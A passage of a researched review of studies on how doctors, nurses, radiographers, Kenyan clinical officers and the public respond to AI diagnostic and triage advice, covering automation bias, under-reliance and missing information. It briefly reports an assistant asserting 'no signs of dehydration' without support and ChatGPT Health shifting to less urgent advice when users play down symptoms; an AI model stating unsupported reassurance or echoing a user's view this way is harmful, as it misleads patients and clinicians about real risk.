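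The last two columns are better evidence that experience helps people judge advice. Students were more likely to abandon a right answer after wrong advice than to correct a wrong answer after right advice, while the reverse was true of the most experienced physicians. Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the AI, since participants also abandoned about 9% of the right answers that matched the AI's advice. The percentages are approximate because the study reports 83% accuracy with right advice, but its counts imply 78%. All the evidence on wrong advice comes from three photographs, which participants found harder than the rest even without AI.

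The photographs did not show how well the eardrum moves, which a doctor usually needs to know to detect fluid behind it. The experts who set the reference diagnoses had pressure-test results that showed this, but participants did not have those results and could not ask for them. With AI support, participants' accuracy on the fluid cases rose from 46% to 66%, and their average confidence in those cases rose from 3.5 to 3.8 on a six-point scale. The experiment did not measure whether they would have ordered the pressure test if they could.

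### Why trainees changed their answers

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked ten radiology residents to give a reason each time they revised an answer. The residents had between 3 and 12 months of experience in breast imaging. They rated 223 breasts on their own, then rated them again at least four weeks later with the output of a commercial AI system and their own earlier answers in front of them. In 2,230 readings, they changed the BI-RADS category 216 times and changed only their confidence 325 times. They had to choose one of three reasons:

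| Reason | Changed the category | Changed only their confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI highlighted an overlooked finding | 36.6% | 5.5% |
| Trusted the AI over their first judgement | 32.4% | 83.4% |
| Other or unclear | 31.0% | 11.1% |

A resident who goes back to the image and sees a missed finding has used the advice as a prompt to check. About a third of the category changes came from trust instead, meaning the resident relied on the AI without reporting a check. The 83.4% is harder to interpret because the list had no option for "the AI agreed with me". Residents who kept the same category had not put the AI's judgement over their own, and many may have just picked the closest option.

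Residents became more confident when they reread the images with AI, but not much more accurate. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 81% of readings, up from 70%, while their exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, which could be chance. They did improve where it may matter most. Of the breasts that the experts placed in category 4 or 5, the range in which doctors consider a biopsy, residents placed 82.3% in that range, up from 72.0%. Nobody reread the images without AI, so some of these changes may have come from seeing the images twice.

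The residents, working unaided, chose the exact category 46.6% of the time. If the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammography experiment were about as accurate unaided, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by roughly 27 points, not 60. The comparison is rough because the images and reference standards differed.

In Cîrlig and colleagues' study, the AI also had less information than the residents, because it analysed only two-dimensional mammograms while they also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin slices. When the AI reported no findings, residents lowered their category 67 times and raised it 12 times. Some of those changes were probably right. But the AI did not analyse the slices, so its negative result was a weak reason to worry less about something visible on them.

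In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) studied 185 medical students who had not yet started hospital placements. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for one case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26, and stayed the same for the other 94. Those who did worst at first gained the most, although some of them would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway.

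Students whose accuracy had changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. Hayden and colleagues take this to mean that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings only weakly support that, because a student whose ranking changed is correct to say that the AI influenced it, whichever way it changed. Asking students whether the chatbot had made their answer better or worse would have tested the claim directly.

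### Physicians with training in AI

Doctors trained in AI might be harder to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, conventional references, or both. The researchers gave half of the physicians unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

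In the preprint, physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1% in the group given errors.

These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound recommendations. If the errors did not affect those cases, the adjusted loss on the three cases with flawed recommendations was about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted GPT-4o, so the loss was probably even larger among those who read a flawed recommendation.

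Physicians in the trial lost 14 points even after 20 hours of training. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30, in which case the course would have cut the loss by about half.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the 12-point difference between the two groups was harm caused by the errors. If physicians would have scored 80% unaided, about 5 of those points would be help that the group given partly wrong advice never received, and about 7 would be damage from the errors. If they would have scored 74% unaided, nearly the whole difference would be missing help. The trial measures the difference between error-free and partly wrong advice, which is useful to anyone choosing a system, but it does not show whether physicians would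 have been better off without one. A follow-up trial tested whether warnings reduce the damage.

The scoring covered possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and recommended next steps. The next steps are the trial's closest measure of whether physicians checked that they had enough information, because a physician who noticed a missing test could request it there. Scoring the next steps separately would show whether flawed advice made physicians less likely to request missing tests.

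### When outcomes contradict the system

Doctors sometimes find out what happened to their patients, and might learn from this that an AI system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with a fictitious disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

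The patients' labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Share given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
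|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

With the effective drug, the physicians' own treatment decisions made the labels look accurate. They treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, so on average about 19 and 14, respectively, would have recovered. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients. This was difficult because only about three "high sensitivity" patients went untreated.

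That explanation does not work for the useless drug, because the same number of patients would have recovered in both groups no matter whom the physicians treated. The physicians also had plenty of evidence that the drug did nothing. They treated about 11 of the "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated, and about 70% of both the treated and the untreated patients recovered. Yet they rated the drug at 47 for those patients.

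Trust in the system did not predict behaviour. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more often.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible at first. The disease was unfamiliar, the physicians had no other information about the patients, and nobody had told them whether the system had passed any tests. This defence is weaker for the final ratings, when the physicians rated a drug whose effects they had just watched. A bigger limitation is that no comparison group saw the same patients without labels, or with labels from a human source. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in the team's earlier study, where the labels did not come from an AI, so the problem may be trust in labels generally. Another limitation is that the physicians were recruited through an online platform,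 where they had identified themselves as doctors.

### Evidence that expertise makes little difference

Most of these experiments are small. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants, a minimum that excluded studies as small as Dratsch's or the aneurysm experiment. According to Jackson and colleagues' 2025 preprint, eleven of the studies examined whether expertise affected how clinicians used the advice. Of those, seven found no clear relationship, and four found that experts followed the advice less often than novices.

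Nine studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. The evidence on attitudes was more consistent. In four of the five studies that measured them, experts found the AI less helpful or trusted it less than non-experts did.

If experts are more sceptical of all advice, they will also reject more correct advice. Jackson and colleagues conclude that experienced clinicians tend to be harder to mislead but also less likely to benefit when the system correctly contradicts them. They also cite hospital trials in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patient outcomes did not change.

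This under-reliance could lead experts to reject many correct answers. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases where an expert and a system disagree, the system is right in 60, the expert is right in 30, and both are wrong in 10. An expert who is always sceptical and overrules the system every time gets 30 right and loses the system's 60 correct answers. An expert who always defers to the system gets 60 right, and one who could tell which of the two was right would get 90.

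Jackson and colleagues note that experts' lower trust may still be appropriate on average, because people who already perform well have less to gain, but that clinicians often could not tell whether a particular recommendation was right. Other evidence suggests that experts do not always reject more good advice than less experienced clinicians do. In the eardrum study, the most experienced physicians were the most willing to correct a wrong answer after receiving correct advice. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists did slightly better than the others when the suggestion was right.

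### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Many studies measure how often clinicians agree with a system overall, which is a poor guide to how often they accept its wrong advice. Suppose novices and experts both accept 80% of right advice, but novices accept 60% of wrong advice and experts only 30%. If the system is right 90% of the time, novices will agree with it 78% of the time and experts 75%. A study of 30 or 40 clinicians could easily miss that three-point difference and report no link between expertise and following advice, even though experts were half as likely to accept an error. The seven studies without a clear link are therefore compatible with the radiology results.

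Looking only at cases with wrong advice avoids this problem but can create another. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents reading breast images, counted an answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. This definition, like that of deference in the dermatology experiments, can make novices look more biased than they are.

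How much accuracy users can lose also depends on how accurate they are without AI. The primary care physicians in the dermatology study had little to lose. On a task where experts start out far more accurate than novices, they can lose more accuracy and still remain more accurate than novices, as they did on the eardrum task.

The task also determines which part of a doctor's training is useful. A radiologist who has seen thousands of brain scans can recognise a harmless variation in an artery, however the AI has marked it. That experience does not help with an invented disease, where the physician has to interpret the recovery rates. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with research training might do this better, but did not test the idea.

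Researchers define "expert" differently. Jackson and colleagues found that studies typically defined it by years of experience or level of training. Hedman and colleagues used years of clinical work, which they admit may not reflect experience with ears. In Cîrlig and colleagues' study, "more experienced" readers were residents with more than six months of breast imaging, who would be considered beginners almost anywhere else.

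In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) compared how senior and junior clinicians checked the output of a system that predicted patients' risk of death or premature birth and let users inspect the records behind each prediction. In screen recordings, nine senior clinicians examined individual points on the risk curve about 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for three junior clinicians. The senior clinicians also moved more often between a patient's history and current results. They took somewhat longer with the system than without it, while the junior clinicians took about a third less time, but neither difference was statistically significant.

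This is some of the most direct evidence that experience changes how people check advice, but three junior clinicians are too few to represent junior doctors in general. The accuracy results also suggest that experience matters. With the system, five senior clinicians at one hospital went from 56% to 80% correct, and three junior ones fell from 73% to 60%, but both changes could be due to chance. The grouping is also uncertain, because the paper defines junior as five years of experience or less but lists only one such participant at that hospital.

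## Nurses, radiographers and other health workers

Suppose a community nurse photographs a sore on a man's shin that has not healed in two months. An app suggests a venous ulcer, which forms when blood drains poorly from the leg, and recommends a tight compression bandage. The suggestion fits what she can see. But tight compression can deprive a leg with narrowed arteries of blood, so somebody should first compare the blood pressures at his ankle and arm, which the photograph does not show.

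The nurse is in a different position from a hospital doctor who gets the same advice. She may know more than the doctor about dressing wounds, but her training may have covered little about diagnosing artery disease. An earlier scan of the man's arteries may be in a hospital record that she cannot open. If she thinks he needs a new scan, she may have to ask someone else to order it.

### Noticing a gap and being able to fill it

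If the nurse applies the bandage without the measurement, she may not have noticed that it was missing, or she may have noticed but had no device to measure with and no clinic that could see him before next week. Her visit notes could look the same either way. A reminder would help only in the first case. In the second case, she needs equipment, permission to order the test, or a quick way to reach somebody who can.

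A simple calculation shows why the difference matters:

share of gaps filled = share noticed × share of noticed gaps the worker can fill

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses notice 60% of important gaps and can fill half of those, so they fill 30% overall. Training that raised the share they notice to 90% would bring the total to 45%, while equipment that raised the share they can fill to 90% would bring it to 54%. A manager could not work out whether to buy the training or the equipment from a study that counted only missing measurements.

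A nurse who cannot get the missing information doesn't have to follow the advice. She can use an ordinary dressing and refer the man for the measurement, as long as somebody will see him soon.

Health workers at the bedside can also have information the system lacks. *Variability in Nurses' Assessments and Concordance of Multimodal Generative AI Models* points out that a picture of a wound cannot capture pain, smell, blood flow, other illnesses or past treatment. Unlike a specialist looking at the photograph from an office, the nurse can smell the wound and ask whether the patient's calf hurts when walking, which is a warning sign of narrowed arteries.

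### Radiographers reading X-rays

Radiographers take X-rays and other scans, and some also help to interpret them. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, mostly from the UK and Ireland. Each participant received three examinations, chosen at random from a set of 21 X-ray examinations of arms, wrists and hands. Participants first judged each image without AI help, then saw a heat map, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis for the whole examination, with a confidence figure.

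The researchers deliberately used an AI system that had done well in the laboratory but did poorly on these hospital images. It was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. In one examination with an abnormality, it was 99.3% confident that there was none.

| Group and AI verdict | Accuracy alone | After the heat map | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
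| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. These are percentage-point differences, although Rainey and colleagues print them with a plain percent sign. Relative to their starting accuracy, the students lost about 16% and the radiographers about 6%.

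The contrast between students and qualified radiographers is weaker than it looks. The final figures for wrong verdicts come from 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly in any condition. The researchers averaged across examinations. Weighting every decision equally reduces the students' loss to about 6 points and leaves the radiographers' at about 4.

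The table may also understate the harm from wrong AI verdicts and overstate the benefit of right ones. Participants gave their first answers about single images but their last answer after seeing every view of the bone, and the extra views probably helped them.

Students said the AI's verdict had changed their mind in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers, yet they gained slightly less when the AI was right. On examinations with an abnormality, qualified radiographers gained 16.4 points from the AI overall, while students lost 3.4. Students were swayed by the AI more often, and they also seem to have been worse at judging when to follow it.

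By the end, average trust in the AI had fallen from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers, on a scale from 0 to 5. Both groups had apparently sensed that something was wrong with the system, but its errors still misled them.

The participants worked on their own devices, and almost half used a phone, so their accuracy was probably lower than it would be at work. They also had no patient with them. A radiographer in a hospital can ask the patient where it hurts and may be able to take another view, so a missing image is one of the easier kinds of missing information to get.

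### Nurses assessing wounds

Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), compared nurses and physicians. They asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany whether photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration (skin softened by too much moisture) at the edge of the wound. Participants judged six photographs alone and then six with an AI suggestion. Half of the suggestions were wrong, and the researchers had not warned anyone that this could happen.

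| Group | Agreement with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Nurses | 39.4% |
| Physicians | 37.5% |
| No certified wound-care training | 45.8% |
| Certified wound-care training | 29.1% |

A "not sure" answer counted as half an agreement. Nobody judged these six photographs without the AI, so the measure also includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided.

Nurses and physicians differed by only two points. After the researchers adjusted for wound-care training, skill, gender and other factors, the gap grew to nine points in the physicians' favour and became statistically significant. The most likely reason is that more of the nurses had the wound-care certificate, which made up for most of the nurses' disadvantage. The researchers suggest that physicians may be more critical of AI. But a hospital deciding who should use the tool would learn more by asking who has the certificate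 than who is a doctor.

A later experiment supports this reading. Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, analysed 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses on the same kind of task. Profession had no significant effect, but formal qualifications, longer experience and better unaided performance were all associated with more correct answers.

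The correctness of the suggestion mattered far more than any of these. A right suggestion multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten compared with a wrong one, so someone who was right 60% of the time with wrong suggestions would be right about 94% of the time with right ones. Overall, adding the AI made no clear difference compared with working alone.

In the first experiment, people who rated the AI as more useful agreed with more of its wrong suggestions. But they gave their ratings at the end, so accepting the suggestions could have raised the ratings. In the later experiment, trust in AI had no significant effect on accuracy.

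A nurse would also find it hard to confirm maceration by looking something up. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* notes that no simple objective test confirms it, so even the reference answers depend partly on expert opinion. These nurses had to rely on their own eyes and training, whereas the medical students in the prescribing experiment could find the answer in a drug reference.

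### Predictions that a patient will get worse

Nurses also watch patients for signs of sudden decline, and AI systems can estimate that risk from patient records. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) covers 9,938 patients at one US academic hospital. Using the predictions was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point lower combined rate of emergency-team calls, transfers to intensive care, and cardiac or respiratory arrests. The study was not a randomised trial, and the result reflects everything the hospital did in response to the predictions, so it can't show how well staff checked them.

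A misleading prediction can do harm in the same setting. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested three forms of AI support with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, as part of a procedure for deciding whether a tool is fit for use. The experiment included too few licensed nurses to show much about how experienced staff respond. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, they argue that bad predictions tend to make experts in several fields perform worse. If so, a hospital cannot assume that its nurses will fall back on their own judgement when the system fails.

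### Referring children for an autism assessment

The autism experiment in the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recruited 21 medical students, doctors training in paediatrics and practising paediatric providers, so it is not evidence about health workers without medical training. But like the nurse with the leg ulcer, many of the participants were judging a condition outside their specialist training.

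Each participant read four children's records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the records, software underlined behaviours that matched the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggested a diagnosis. Participants were right in 20 of 32 decisions (62.5%) when the suggestion was correct and in 4 of 10 (40.0%) when it was wrong. Without the software they were right in 28 of 42 (66.7%), so they did no better with correct suggestions than with none.

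When the suggestion was wrong, participants who had not finished medical training got none of four answers right, while those who had finished got four of six right. The effect of a wrong suggestion differed significantly by training (p = 0.031), but with so few answers, one or two different ones could have changed that.

Six of the ten decisions with wrong suggestions also concerned a single child, whose record still contained, by mistake, a sentence saying that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not. Two of the six participants who saw that suggestion chose correctly, compared with three of the six who read the record without the software. Those who chose wrongly may have overlooked or discounted the sentence, but the case is a poor test of diagnostic judgement because the record stated the diagnosis.

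The scoring is also a problem for studying missing information. A careful clinician refers a child when the record isn't enough to decide. But the correct answer was an expert's diagnosis, so referring a child who turned out not to have autism apparently counted as a mistake, even if the record left real doubt.

### Clinical officers in Kenya

Much better evidence comes from 16 primary care clinics that a private company, Penda Health, runs in and around Nairobi. Most of their patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Clinical officers have authority that many nurses lack, but they often have no senior colleague to ask.

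Penda added an LLM assistant, based on GPT-4o, to its record system. In the first version, described in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, the clinician pressed a button and chose a type of feedback. The fullest type covered gaps in the history, examination and tests as well as the diagnosis, so it gave clinicians some help checking whether they had enough information, which the leg-ulcer app did not.

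In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which officers used this feedback. They found a safety concern in 37% of the officers' original notes and potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the assistant's responses. Some of the researchers work for Penda.

The assistant did prompt some officers to look again. One child came in with a cough and abdominal pain, and the assistant flagged long-standing soiling and possible constipation. The officer then examined the child, added a diagnosis and planned treatment. Across the sample, officers revised the recorded history or examination in 131 consultations and the tests in 98. In some of those edits, officers may only have recorded what they already knew.

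It also missed gaps in the information, and sometimes filled them with unsupported statements. It did not mention the need for a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. In another response, it stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the notes did not mention hydration at all. That statement would have falsely reassured an officer who had forgotten to check.

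Officers acted at least partly on harmful advice in 67 of 115 cases (58%) but on helpful advice in only 22%. The two figures are not a fair comparison, so they don't show that officers were drawn to bad advice. When the researchers audited the most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as when the assistant endorsed an unsuitable treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer could "follow" that advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice meant changing the plan, often with other patients waiting.

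Under-reliance was the more common problem. In 362 consultations, officers kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the assistant, more than five times the number in which harmful advice reached the final notes.

Some officers who seemed to under-rely on the assistant may have been unable to follow its advice. It occasionally recommended tests that the clinics did not offer or medicines that they did not stock. An officer who agreed with such a recommendation but could not carry it out would look the same in the record as one who had ignored it. The reviewers judged very few responses unsuited to local conditions, so this probably explains only a small part of the apparent under-reliance. But Agweyu and colleagues report that officers lost confidence in the assistant when its advice didn't fit their clinic, which could have made them ignore useful advice later.

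### Whether patients did better

The same team then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a newer version of the assistant, which gave feedback automatically and marked critical concerns in red. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

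Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. Adjusting for differences between clinics and officers reversed the direction of the result. The adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was also compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. One likely reason for the reversal is that the groups had different mixes of patients, since a single clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other.

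The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large increase in harm over those two weeks is also unlikely. An independent panel attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the assistant.

Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher, with the odds of a better rating about 70% higher for each. Officers could copy the assistant's text into their notes, so part of this improvement may be in the writing. The trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic use for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure, which should have directly reflected better decisions.

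Reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 72% of cases. Even if every decision to ignore an alert was unjustified, most of the unjustified decisions came from officers who followed at least part of the advice. These officers had noticed the warning, so a more prominent one might not help. It would be more useful to know whether they disagreed with the rest of the advice, ran out of time, or had a patient who could not pay for the test.

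### Where no specialist is available

The case for accepting some errors is stronger in these clinics than in a hospital with specialists on site, because the realistic alternative to an officer with an AI assistant is usually the same officer without one. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the wealthy countries of the OECD, according to the Kenyan trial report. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* reports that Nigeria has 1.83 skilled health workers of all kinds per 1,000 people, below the 4.45 that the World Health Organization recommends.

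In the 2024 review, the assistant helped to remove or reduce a risk in about 80 of every 1,000 consultations, and its harmful advice appeared in the final notes of about 46. By this rough measure, it did more good than harm unless the average harmful recommendation was at least about 1.8 times as damaging as the average risk it reduced (118 ÷ 67). The calculation favours the assistant by assuming that officers would not have corrected those risks themselves, but it also counts against the assistant some harmful advice that repeated mistakes the officers had already made.

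AI advice is valuable where staff are scarce, but the scarcity also means that fewer people are available to catch its errors. If the nurse with the leg-ulcer app works for a hospital, a wound specialist may see the man the following week and take the bandage off, but a clinical officer's patient may see nobody else. Penda's clinics had their own laboratories, regular audits and peer review, so their results may not carry over to a community health worker who visits homes alone. That worker has less training and so might gain more from good advice, but would also be less able to recognise that a test is missing or to get one.

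## Patients and the public

Suppose a student gets a severe headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light, and he asks a chatbot what to do. In an emergency department, a nurse would ask him how the headache began, and a doctor would interpret his answers. At home, he has to choose which facts to type and judge the reply himself.

Patients need the same knowledge to describe their symptoms fully and to notice what a chatbot fails to ask. A headache that comes on suddenly can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. A patient who doesn't know that may leave out how the headache began, and won't notice if the chatbot fails to ask. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of patients don't know that a sudden start matters, and that all of them leave it out. If only the patients are checking, 30% of patients would get an answer without anybody noticing the gap. If a nurse who overlooks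 30% of such gaps also read each exchange, the figure would fall to 9%.

### A trial with members of the public

The student comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in everyday medical situations. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage, and revised them until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person in each scenario should consider. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

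Most participants completed two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

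| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

According to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, people with a chatbot were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and about equally good at choosing what to do. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

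Participants would have named a relevant condition far more often if they had pasted in the whole scenario and copied the answer, so these results are not straightforward evidence of over-trust. To see what went wrong, we have to look at what participants told the AI and what they took from its replies.

### Where the right answer got lost

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on average. In conversations with participants, they named one in about 69%, and participants included one in their final answers in at most 34.5%. The rate was therefore roughly 26 percentage points lower in the conversations than with the full scenario, and at least 34 points lower again in the participants' final answers.

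Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In the other nine, they apparently never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, details that could have pointed Command R+ towards gallstones.

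A missing fact can be the fault of the person who left it out or of the model that didn't ask for it. The counts don't show which was at fault, because they don't separate facts that participants volunteered from facts they gave in reply to a question. Some participants also made it harder for the model to help by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

Two participants with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, but advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

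The second person had left out a decisive fact, and GPT-4o could have asked for it. But the advice was also wrong given the facts GPT-4o had, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, which is an emergency too. A doctor reading the conversation could have caught the mistake by checking either whether the advice was correct or whether the information was sufficient. The person had no obvious reason to check either, since resting in the dark sounds like sensible advice for a headache.

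More information did not always help. In two conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added incorrect ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia".

The larger loss came after the models made their suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. If participants had picked from the models' suggestions at random, about 34% of their picks would have been relevant, so their own judgement improved the selection only slightly. Many of them therefore under-relied on correct suggestions. Following the models more often would not have solved this on its own, because most of the suggestions were wrong.

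Participants judged the answers in some odd ways. One cited the fact that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately held back a fact to test the model's suggestions against it later, which is a reasonable check for correctness but gives the model less information. Some participants did catch mistakes. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, one person steered the conversation back to a correct conclusion.

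The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores in each scenario were unrelated to those of the real people. The interviews with simulated patients in CRAFT-MD and AgentClinic may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model collects information from real patients.

The participants were also only pretending to be patients. They had every relevant fact in writing and still left some out, whereas a sick person may not have noticed a symptom at all. But people with a real headache have more reason to describe it fully than people earning £2.25 for a survey. The experiment can't show which difference matters more.

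### Newer systems and ChatGPT Health

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. One of the researchers addresses this in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, arguing that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. But much of the newer research gives models written cases without involving patients, so it can show whether the advice has improved, but not whether people describe their symptoms better or use good advice when they get it.

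The most widely reported of these tests examined ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Users can connect wearable devices and upload lab results, according to Mount Sinai, the New York health system whose researchers ran the test. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases in 16 versions each. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

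ChatGPT correctly identified classic emergencies such as strokes. But epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports a marked shift towards less urgent advice when a message played down the symptoms, with an odds ratio of 11.7. The chatbot may therefore repeat a patient's own view that the symptoms are probably nothing. An odds ratio of 11.7 would raise a 10% chance of less urgent advice to about 57%.

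The 52% figure is much less reliable than it looks. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that it comes from just four of the 60 cases. Two describe an asthma attack, and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 answers counted as not urgent enough, but the physician who audited the cases for the study disagreed that the asthma patients needed to go to an emergency department immediately.

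In the original test, the system also had to choose one of four letters and was not allowed to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not to ChatGPT Health itself. They varied the wording of the cases and the answer format.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct urgency, all 60 cases | Not urgent enough, four emergency cases |
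|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
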